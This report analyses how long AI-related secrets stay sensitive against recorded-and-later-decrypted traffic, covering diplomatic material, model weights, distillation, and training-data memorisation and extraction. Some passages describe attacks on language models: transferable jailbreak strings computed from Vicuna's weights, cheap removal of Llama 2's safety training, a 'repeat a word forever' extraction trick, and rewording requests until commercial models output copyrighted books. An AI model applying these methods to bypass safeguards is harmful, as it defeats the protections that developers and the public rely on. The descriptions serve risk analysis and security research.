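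A more recent example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024, according to the White House. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. All of this was valuable immediately, so its theft isn't evidence that the hackers were waiting for a quantum computer.

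In August 2025, a joint advisory from agencies in 13 countries described Chinese hackers using the capture functions of routers they controlled to record network administrators' login traffic. In at least one case, the router's settings stored the key protecting this traffic in an easily reversed form, so the hackers could have decrypted the recordings later on their own computers. This resembles harvest now, decrypt later, but with a stolen key and probably a wait of days rather than years.

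Official assertions are more direct but less well supported. In October 2026, the NSA (2026) stated that adversaries were "already employing" harvest now, decrypt later. Its December announcement repeated the point, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the passage. Neither NSA statement names a country or describes a case.

The NSA is well placed to know what other intelligence services do, and it can't say how it knows without risking its sources. But it's also trying to persuade slow organisations to migrate, and harvesting is its most alarming argument. On their own, the statements are only weak evidence. Together with the retention rules, the documented access to networks and the low cost of storage, they make it very likely that several governments keep some encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Nobody outside those governments knows how much they keep or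 whose traffic it is.

No public case shows anyone storing encrypted traffic from an AI company, or from a government office working on AI, to decrypt it later. There would probably be no public case even if the practice were routine, since a passive tap leaves no trace. The US government revealed Venona, its program to decrypt stored Soviet messages, only in 1995, about half a century after most of the messages were sent. Links to the leading AI companies and the agencies they deal with would be obvious targets for a similar archive today, but this is an inference from motive and means.

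### How long AI communications stay sensitive

A message about AI can contain some facts that go out of date in months and others that matter for decades. Evidence from Venona and the classification rules helps estimate how long five kinds of government communication must stay secret. All the estimates are rough.

**Negotiating positions.** A government's instructions to its negotiators, such as the weakest limit on AI training it would accept, are most valuable before the talks end. Two years seems a reasonable estimate of how long they must stay secret, though international talks often take longer than planned. Diplomats' reports home stay sensitive for longer because they describe disagreements among ministers, pressure on allies and who can be persuaded of what. Some of those people will still be in politics 15 years later, and the same countries may be negotiating again. For the most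 candid material, the legal period of 25 years is a sensible upper limit.

**Assessments of rivals' capabilities.** Models improve so quickly that a report that a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one will be mostly of historical interest in two years. How the government found out may still be sensitive. If only five people knew about a failed training run, a report of it could expose a source even after the model is obsolete. Human sources can be in danger for the rest of their lives, so 50 years is a reasonable time to keep their identities secret. A hacked network or a hidden microphone will usually stop working much sooner, perhaps within 5 to 15 years.

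**Verification data.** If countries agree to limit AI training, they'll need to check each other's compliance, perhaps by counting chips, measuring data centres' electricity use or inspecting records of what the chips have computed. The agreement would give the rival much of this data, so the secrets would be whatever a country withholds from inspectors or learns about weaknesses in the inspections. A list of chips might matter for five years, until newer chips replace most of them. Buildings and power connections last longer. A cheater could exploit a flaw in the monitoring equipment for as long as inspectors relied on that equipment, which could easily be 15 years. The American rules similarly allow information about current vulnerabilities to stay secret past the 25-year limit if nobody has fixed them.

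**Results of dangerous-capability tests.** Governments and companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The scores are useful for about a year, since by then the company will have replaced the model and may have published a summary. Secret test questions need to stay secret for as long as testers use them. The model's answers can need protection for much longer, because working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous stay dangerous. Both American and French rules protect information about such weapons for longer than almost anything else.

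An attacker able to build a quantum computer will probably be a state with its own biologists and AI models, and may learn nothing new from the answers in a ten-year-old test. The danger would be greater if that state passed the answers on or lost control of them. Twenty-five years is a cautious estimate of how long instructions that would work must stay secret, and the law might require longer.

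**Vulnerability reports.** When an AI company finds a flaw in widely used software, it may tell a government agency before it tells the public. The report is worth stealing until most users have installed a fix, which often takes weeks or months. Flaws in chips, industrial equipment or old systems that nobody updates can go unfixed for 10 years or more. Reports on how to bypass an AI model's own safeguards lose their value sooner, usually when the company changes or retires the model.

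Reports on cryptography are unusual because a patch doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic gave its lattice results to the government before publishing them, so the results needed to stay secret only briefly. But details of the discoveries behind the government's December warning remain restricted. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, the details will be valuable for as long as anyone holds recordings of elliptic-curve traffic containing secrets that still matter, perhaps decades.

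An attacker who can steal such a report by decrypting a recording can already break elliptic curves, so it has less need of instructions for doing so. But a government with one slow quantum computer would still want a method that ran on ordinary processors.

The table below combines these lifetimes with the arrival curves fitted to the 2025 expert survey. Each percentage is the chance that a CRQC exists before the information stops mattering, if someone records it today. The percentages leave out the possibility of a mathematical attack, and anything beyond 15 years is extrapolation.

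| Communication | Short-lived part | Chance of a CRQC in time | Long-lived part | Chance of a CRQC in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating positions | Instructions, 2 years | 1.5–6.5% | Frank reports on ministers and allies, 25 years | 85–92% |
| Assessments of rivals | Findings, 2 years | 1.5–6.5% | Identities of human sources, 50 years | Over 99% |
| Verification data | Lists of chips, 5 years | 8–22% | Flaws in monitoring equipment, 15 years | 51–70% |
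| Dangerous-capability tests | Scores, 1 year | 0.4–2.5% | Working weapons instructions, 25 years | 85–92% |
| Vulnerability reports | Software flaws, 6 months | 0.1–0.9% | Flaws in equipment nobody updates, 10 years | 28–49% |

A document needs protection for as long as its longest-lived secret. If someone emails an assessment that would be sensitive for two years but includes a source's name, the email needs protection for 50. Intelligence agencies already write versions of their reports that leave out the source so that they can share them more widely. Leaving out sources would also reduce the damage from harvested traffic, and unlike a faster migration to post-quantum encryption, it doesn't depend on whether the other end of the connection has upgraded.

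Code names also help if people use them sparingly. The KGB referred to its agents by cover names, and analysts needed years of cross-checking and FBI investigation to identify them. Most of the still-unidentified cover names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer. A modern attacker could use AI models to compare decrypted messages with travel records and staff lists, so a code name would probably protect an identity less well today.

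## Measurements of how fast model weights lose value

Classification rules set release dates for diplomatic cables, but no law does so for model weights. Weights still lose value over time because companies keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone may download. Once one of these is as good as a stolen model, the stolen model is worth much less to the thief. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up.

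The answer depends on what a thief wants the weights for. They could provide:

- a competitive lead, since a company or government with a better model than its rivals can sell it or use it to speed up its own research
- money saved on training a similar model
- a capability for harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons, once the thief has removed the safeguards
- help in attacking later models from the same company, which may share some of the stolen model's flaws.

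### How long a lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary one on 3 December 2026. Raschka used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available proprietary model to score that high, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

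The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, and will shrink again only when a better open model comes out, so an average over time is more informative than a figure for release day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

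Epoch's four-month figure comes from a test that is generous to open models. Because scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag was six months. The average gap in scores was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

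Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. They were also improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because the lag on Epoch's index has grown and Mozilla says that the gap resets with every release cycle.

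Other tests give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. CAISI also found GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were 4–6 months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months behind on eight with private questions.

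This is probably because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. Epoch suspects that open-model developers do more of this, which would make its estimate too low. A thief would want a model that works on new problems, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Once the leading models nearly solve a test, for instance, scores bunch together at the top and the lag looks shorter than it is.

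| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

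All these lags start when the public can first use the closed model. The company will have had the weights for longer, and may have sent them between sites weeks or months before launch. But if a thief has unreleased models of its own that are better than any open model, the stolen weights lose their value sooner.

### Money saved on training

A thief who decrypts a recording saves what it would then cost to train an equally good model, which is much less than the owner paid. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $30,000 in ten years. Ten years is a long way to extrapolate, but even with a halving time of 14 months, the saving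 would fall to under $3 million. Cheaper chips would reduce it further.

In practice the saving on training costs disappears much sooner, once the thief can download an equally good open model.

Old weights also cost more to run than newer ones of the same ability. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. Mozilla lists an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. According to Epoch's *Open-weight models* page, models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. An attacker who decrypted a 2-terabyte model after a year or two would need a rack of expensive chips to run it, but might get the same quality from a free model on a gaming computer.

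### Retirement dates and paid work

Companies' decisions to retire models also indicate how fast weights lose value. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it. It retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 16 months and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 12. A company usually retires a model when it could earn more by running a different one on the same chips. By then the weights have little commercial value even to their owner, who already has the customers and the software needed to run the model.

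The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic usefulness. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who decrypted the weights behind the best 2025 agent in November 2026 would have had a model that could do about a seventeenth as many of the projects as Claude Fable 5.2.

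That is four halvings in 13 months, or a half-life of about three months. This estimate probably overstates the usual rate of decline. The first score was close to zero, which makes any later ratio look large, and from 41.3% the score can rise by at most a factor of 2.4 before reaching 100%. Some of the improvement may also come from better software around the model instead of better weights.

### An estimate of the secrecy lifetime

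Three steps turn these measurements into a value for the secrecy lifetime, X:

1. An equally good open model arrives 3 to 10 months after a closed one comes out.
2. The company may send the weights over a network up to six months before release. This is an assumption, but adding it gives an X of 3 to 16 months.
3. If the lead shrinks steadily over that time, half the value is gone halfway through, after 1.5 to 8 months. Training costs suggest a half-life of about eight months and the Remote Labor Index about three.

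A half-life of three to nine months therefore seems reasonable for the commercial value of weights. The earlier examples, which used an X of 18 months and a half-life of one year, were somewhat cautious. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions and applies the formula for gradually decaying value to weights worth $1 billion to the adversary.

| Half-life | Expected share lost | Expected loss |
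|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1–0.7% | $1–7 million |
| 6 months | 0.4–2% | $4–19 million |
| 9 months | 0.8–3% | $8–33 million |
| 12 months (assumed earlier) | 1–5% | $14–49 million |

Even the smallest of these sums far exceeds the cost of storing the recording, so an intelligence service that already has a tap on the right cable might as well keep the weights. Installing a tap or building a quantum computer for this purpose would be much harder to justify.

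A mathematical attack could come sooner, while the weights are still valuable. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that the US government is preparing companies for when criminals have the same AI capabilities as the American laboratories. The lag figures give a rough idea of when that might be. If other developers are less than a year or so behind, some of them could have models by the end of 2027 that can find the weaknesses unreleased American models found in 2026.

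If such a weakness led to a practical attack in January 2028, weights recorded in January 2027 with a six-month half-life would still have a quarter of their value. If the attacker had to wait for a quantum computer in 2034, the weights would have about 1/16,000 of their value left. Using the earlier illustrative figure of a 5% chance per year of a mathematical attack, the expected loss for these weights rises from 0.4–2% to about 4–5%.

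### Attacks on later models

Someone who holds a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, and so search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Some of these inputs also work on other models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a small open model, to compute strings of odd-looking text that made it answer forbidden questions. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers did not have, but rarely on Claude 2. The researchers thought this might be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

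By the same logic, an old model should be a useful guide to a successor trained on similar data, and less useful once the company changes its methods. No one seems to have measured how quickly that usefulness fades. If it has a half-life of one to two years, the expected loss is 1–12% of this part of the value. An attacker may also have a good alternative, because an open model trained on the target's outputs could serve the same purpose.

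### Harm doesn't go out of date in the same way

A model that can break into an unpatched computer in 2026 will still be able to break into it in 2036, even though better models will exist by then and nobody will pay much for the old one. The lag figures matter here because they indicate when stealing the weights stops adding to the danger, which happens once anyone can download an equally capable model.

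The owner's safeguards won't be much of an obstacle to someone who has stolen a model's weights. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team described how Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Filters that run alongside a model are even easier to avoid, since the thief can leave them out.

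The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking, which is easier to test safely than weapons design. It found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, and one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

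The lag on one difficult benchmark was also short. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any part of its CyScenarioBench test. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July, has now done so too.

But a lag in months doesn't show how much better the newest closed models are. In April 2026, two of them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the most recent frontier models at hacking tasks. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model in October was at the level the best closed models had reached in March or April, around the time of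 those jumps. Open models may take longer to match them than they took to match earlier ones.

Open models that reach a dangerous level of capability often have weak safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting. Epoch gave GLM-5.3, a freely available model, Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

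Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 to organisations that apply for access for cybersecurity or biomedical research. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A thief with the weights would bypass both the application process and the safeguards. If open models remain 6 to 10 months behind on dangerous abilities, one as capable as Mythos 5.2 should appear between May and September 2027, and the extra danger from a stolen copy would mostly end then.

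Some of the danger from hacking fades earlier, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Defenders have less scope to do this in biology, because they can't patch the human body as they can software. The lag in biological capabilities is also much less certain than the lag in hacking.

### When no open substitute arrives

The short lifetime of weights depends on companies continuing to release strong open models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of AI models for cyber risk do not yet cover open models. Chinese companies produce most of the best open models, so an American ban would remove a few substitutes but leave the leading ones. China could also decide to stop their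 release, perhaps after a serious attack that used an open model.

The next table shows how the result would change in different scenarios. Each percentage is the chance, based on the survey curves, that a CRQC will exist while stolen weights still offer something unavailable elsewhere.

| Case | How long the weights matter | Chance of a CRQC in time |
|---|---|---|
| Open models stay 6–10 months behind | 6–10 months | 0.1–2% |
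| Progress slows by half and the lag doubles | 12–20 months | 0.4–5% |
| A military model in equipment used for 10 years | 10 years | 28–49% |
| A 15-year halt to the training of stronger models | 15 years | 51–70% |

Slower progress makes only a modest difference, but a long halt would change the result completely. If the major powers agreed in 2027 not to train anything stronger for 15 years, weights recorded that year would still be near the frontier in 2042. A company that relies on weights becoming obsolete is therefore assuming there will be no such agreement. AI might also contribute less to quantum engineering under a halt, in which case the CRQC would probably arrive later than the curves show.

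Even then, the recording would help some adversaries much more than others. A country whose own companies were six months behind when the halt began would gain only six months of progress, because it would still have its own weights. A country with no advanced models would gain far more, but is unlikely to have an early quantum computer. A ban on open releases alone would have a similar effect, because governments and companies could still train new models in private.

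This also limits the danger from harmful capabilities. As with the answers in old capability tests, the first owners of a CRQC would probably have better AI of their own, so the main danger is that they would pass the weights on or lose control of them.

Military models are the clearest exception. A model that an air force trains on secret radar recordings may never have a public equivalent, and it may stay in use for as long as the aircraft it was built for. An enemy who decrypted the weights could look for signals that the model misreads. Weights may also reveal private data that the model memorised in training, which can stay sensitive after the model is obsolete. For such models, 10 years is a more sensible value for X than 10 months. But militaries often move these models on disks, or over links with hand-installed keys, so an enemy may have no usable recording to decrypt.

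In another possible future, the first company or country to automate AI research can improve its models so quickly that no one catches up. Its weights would be extraordinarily valuable for a few months, but decrypting them in 2034 would be far too late. The more decisive a short lead is, the less a rival gains by recording encrypted weights and waiting, and the more reason it has to steal them directly.

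### Direct theft

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights describes five security levels. Level 1 can stop amateurs, while level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. Security at that level would protect them from ordinary criminals but not from a moderately determined government.

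Ladish also thought that reaching level 5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take five years. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't. These informed guesses are almost three years old, and security has improved since. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave its network, which makes it harder to remove terabytes unnoticed. It said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

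So far, the best-known leaks of weights have needed little skill. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early version of one of its models. State hackers have stolen other well-guarded secrets. Ladish's examples include plans for the F-35 fighter, which Chinese hackers obtained partly through less secure contractors. AI companies now have a similar problem because they share weights with cloud providers and government laboratories.

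A thief who breaks in gets the weights immediately, when they are worth most. Suppose that weights have a six-month half-life and a 10% chance per year of being stolen directly. The owner then loses about 7% of their value on average, compared with 0.4–2% from a recording, even assuming that an attacker has made one. The average losses are equal when the yearly chance of direct theft is about 0.5–3%, close to the threshold from the cost-of-delay model. If Ladish's guess is still roughly right, the chance of theft by a determined state is well above that range.

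Limits on outgoing data can stop an intruder from copying out the weights, but the company has to let its own transfers through. An eavesdropper on the cable can record those transfers without access to the company's computers and has no outgoing traffic to hide. Better protection against direct theft could therefore make recording relatively more attractive, unless the company also protects its transfers with hybrid key exchange.

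### Distillation

A rival can also get much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models, but the leading companies forbid others to use their outputs to train competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and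 they can see how many questions an account asks but not how much a rival's model improved as a result.

If the accusation is right, the copying was cheap. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost about $240,000. Ten times as many tokens would cost $2.4 million, and the results would arrive within weeks.

A distilled copy can learn only from the answers the original model gives, so it may miss abilities that safeguards block. It can also learn to imitate good answers without learning to solve harder problems. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at developing exploits. A thief who wants the most dangerous abilities, or wants to search the exact weights for flaws, still has a reason to steal the original.

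Distillation may also be one reason open models follow so closely behind. If American companies became much better at preventing it, the lag might grow and their weights would stay valuable for longer. The 2026 figures can't show by how much, because nobody knows how far behind open models would be without distillation.

### Is AI infrastructure unusually exposed?

In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, argued that AI infrastructure is unusually exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. This is partly true because a transfer of weights between two known buildings is easy to identify and cheap to store.

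Weights are among the least exposed of the secrets considered so far. The chance that a quantum computer arrives before an open model catches up is only 0.1–2%, compared with 85–92% for one arriving within a diplomatic cable's 25-year lifetime. Weights don't need decades of protection, even though training a model is enormously expensive, because spending on training also produces the better models that soon replace it.

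The claim is more convincing for other traffic on the same networks, because a better model released next year won't make a customer's medical questions any less private.

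## Studies of how long training data and algorithmic insights stay sensitive

Comparisons with open models track how fast weights lose their value, but no benchmark does this for training data or algorithmic insights. How long training data stay sensitive depends mostly on what they contain. An insight stays valuable until rivals work it out themselves or hire someone who knows it.

### Public text and purchased data

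Public web pages, books and code are not secret, but a company may still want to hide which sources it chose and how it filtered them. Those choices are knowledge about how to train a model, and they become less sensitive over time in the same way as other algorithmic insights.

Some of the data that companies pay for does need protection. Trade-secret law protects information for as long as the owner keeps it secret and benefits from doing so. Licensing contracts give a rough idea of how long buyers expect data to be useful. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was for five years, and in the same year HarperCollins asked authors to license their books for AI training for three years. The text in these deals was not secret, so the terms don't show how long data needs to stay secret.

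Answers commissioned from specialists probably lose value sooner, because a model learns little from examples it can already match. In November 2023, researchers published GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists wrote to be hard for everyone else. GPT-4 answered 39% correctly, and specialists answered 65%. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten specialists on a selected subset of the questions.

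The earlier example used a half-life of five years for specially commissioned data, which now looks too long for most such data. With a half-life of one to two years, the expected loss on a recording made today falls from 19–31% of the data's value to 1–12%. Measurements that a model can't generate, such as a company's own laboratory results, could keep their value for longer.

### Personal records

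The law protects some personal information for longer than a lifetime. The US health privacy rule covers a patient's records until 50 years after death. The rule had no end date until 2013, when the government added one, partly to help historians. France keeps medical secrets closed for 25 years after death, or for 120 years after birth if the date of death is unknown. The US National Archives withholds individual census answers for 72 years.

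Genetic data may need protection for longer still. Nobody can change their genome, and each child inherits half of it. In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that searching a database of 1.28 million people's genetic profiles would find a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent. An attacker who decrypts such a database could therefore learn about people who never gave a sample, including some born after the attacker recorded it.

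No law sets a comparable period for conversations with chatbots, but many contain the same kinds of information. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues studied real conversations with OpenAI's models and found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents. Other users described their sexual preferences or drug use, which a search for names and addresses would miss.

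Some of this data stops being sensitive. Payment cards expire within a few years, and people change their telephone numbers. But a student who tells a chatbot about an addiction in 2026 could be a government minister in 2046, and a foreign intelligence service might then find the conversation more useful than when it was new.

A company's deletion rules don't apply to an eavesdropper's copy. In August 2025, Anthropic said it would keep conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them, and normally for 30 days otherwise.

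Both survey curves put the chance of a CRQC within 40 years at about 99%, although the curves deserve little weight that far out. For health records and the most private conversations, almost the only uncertainty is whether anyone recorded the encrypted data, as with the 50-year identity records in the cost-of-delay study.

### Early experiments on what models memorise

Model weights can also contain personal data. A model memorises a passage if training leaves a recoverable copy of it in the weights. Researchers usually test for this by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the passage.

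*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises the early work on extracting training data from models. In a 2021 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, then ranked the passages by how likely they were to come from its training data. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were training text, including one person's name, address and telephone number. They later showed that larger models memorise more, that models memorise a passage more when it is repeated more often in the training data, and that longer prompts make extraction easier.

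In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped and began to produce unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

### Whole books

More recent experiments have recovered much longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

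This threshold is much stricter than it looks. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), and ordinary predictable prose rarely comes close to that.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised a few books almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly the whole text.

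The method requires the probability of each token, which anyone holding the weights can calculate. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't see these probabilities and has to get past the company's safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether extraction still works under those conditions. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more.

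Two models complied immediately. For the other two, the researchers had to vary the spelling and word order of the request until the model answered. They then counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
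| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the figures don't show which models are safer. The researchers also mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

The evidence is much weaker for a widely cited claim that models can reproduce 85–90% of a book after a little extra training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that the researchers prompted the model with detailed summaries of each excerpt, sampled 100 answers to each summary, and counted every match of five words or more anywhere in the book. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Five-word matches such as "two cups on the table" can occur by chance, and the summaries may have given away some of the wording.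 Cooper agrees that the study found some real copying, in passages hundreds of words long, and that extra training can bring out text a model memorised earlier.

### Personal details

A private fact may appear only once in a training set, unlike famous novels, which appear many times on the internet. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reveal such facts, using models whose training data are public. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before a real email address or telephone number and checked whether it produced the address or number.

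The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers right. Most of these successes were not really leaks, because the prompts often contained the person's name, from which the model could guess the address, or a fax number that differed from the telephone number by a digit or two. On prompts without such clues, the success rate was almost zero in all 32 languages the team tested.

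*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports on another experiment, in which GPT-J-6B received 5,000 prompts that contained only a blank email header and so gave no clues about any address. On average, the replies included 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data, or about one new address for every 13 prompts. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, so many of the addresses were about 25 years old. But the Enron archive has been public for decades, and a blank header closely matches the way its messages begin. The model would probably reveal much less about someone who appeared in its training data only once.

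Companies often remove duplicates from training data to reduce memorisation. This may help less when they fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of documents, such as customer records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which personal details the models revealed.

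### What old weights could still reveal

If a company trained a model on private records, an attacker who decrypts the obsolete weights in 2036 could try to extract those records, some of which might still be sensitive.

The measured rates suggest that an attacker could extract only a small share of the private details in a model's training data. If the data included one detail about each of 10 million people, an attacker could recover 108,000 of them at the 1.08% rate, but would need to know the text that came before each one and could have guessed most of them from that text. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that gave little more than a person's name. For email addresses, these worked at most 0.06% of the time, which would be at most 6,000 people, including some lucky guesses.

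The attacker would also have trouble knowing which details were true. Real and invented telephone numbers look the same, and the attacker, unlike researchers, can't check the model's answers against its training data.

These estimates could still be too low. The personal-data experiments used old and fairly small models, and larger ones tend to memorise more. An attacker with the weights can calculate probabilities for millions of guesses or retrain the model to make it output memorised text. Extraction methods will also improve while the recording is in storage, and the owner can't update the recorded copy to resist them.

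The evidence therefore supports treating only some weights as long-lived secrets. A hospital's model fine-tuned on patients' notes may need protection for decades even if it has no strategic value. With a general-purpose model, an eavesdropper looking for private information would learn much more by recording users' conversations than by recording the weights, since decrypting the conversations gives their complete text.

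### How soon rivals find undisclosed methods

The AI method whose spread has the clearest dates is the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of one such model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well, but it did not publish the details of its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

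The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days after OpenAI's o1 preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it published the method and weights of its R1 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley had used the same approach to teach a small model an arithmetic game for about $30.

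OpenAI had the idea for longer than 130 days. In November 2023, journalists reported on an internal project called Q*, apparently an early version of this work. The method stayed out of public view for about 14 months after those reports.

The o1 announcement itself showed rivals that the approach worked and that results improved with more training and more thinking time, so they knew the effort would be worthwhile. A company that used such a model only internally might have kept the method secret for longer.

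Cryptography offers some older comparisons. GCHQ mathematicians invented both key-exchange methods that a quantum computer would break, several years before academics published them. Engineers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt similar messages, long before anyone outside the company described it.

| Method | Known in secret | Published by others | Gap |
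|---|---|---|---|
| Training reasoning models | By November 2023 | January 2025 | 14 months |
| Diffie–Hellman | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

Very few people outside governments and a handful of companies worked on ciphers in the 1970s, while thousands now work on AI models. This probably explains much of the difference. The table also includes only methods that somebody eventually published, so it would miss any that are still secret.

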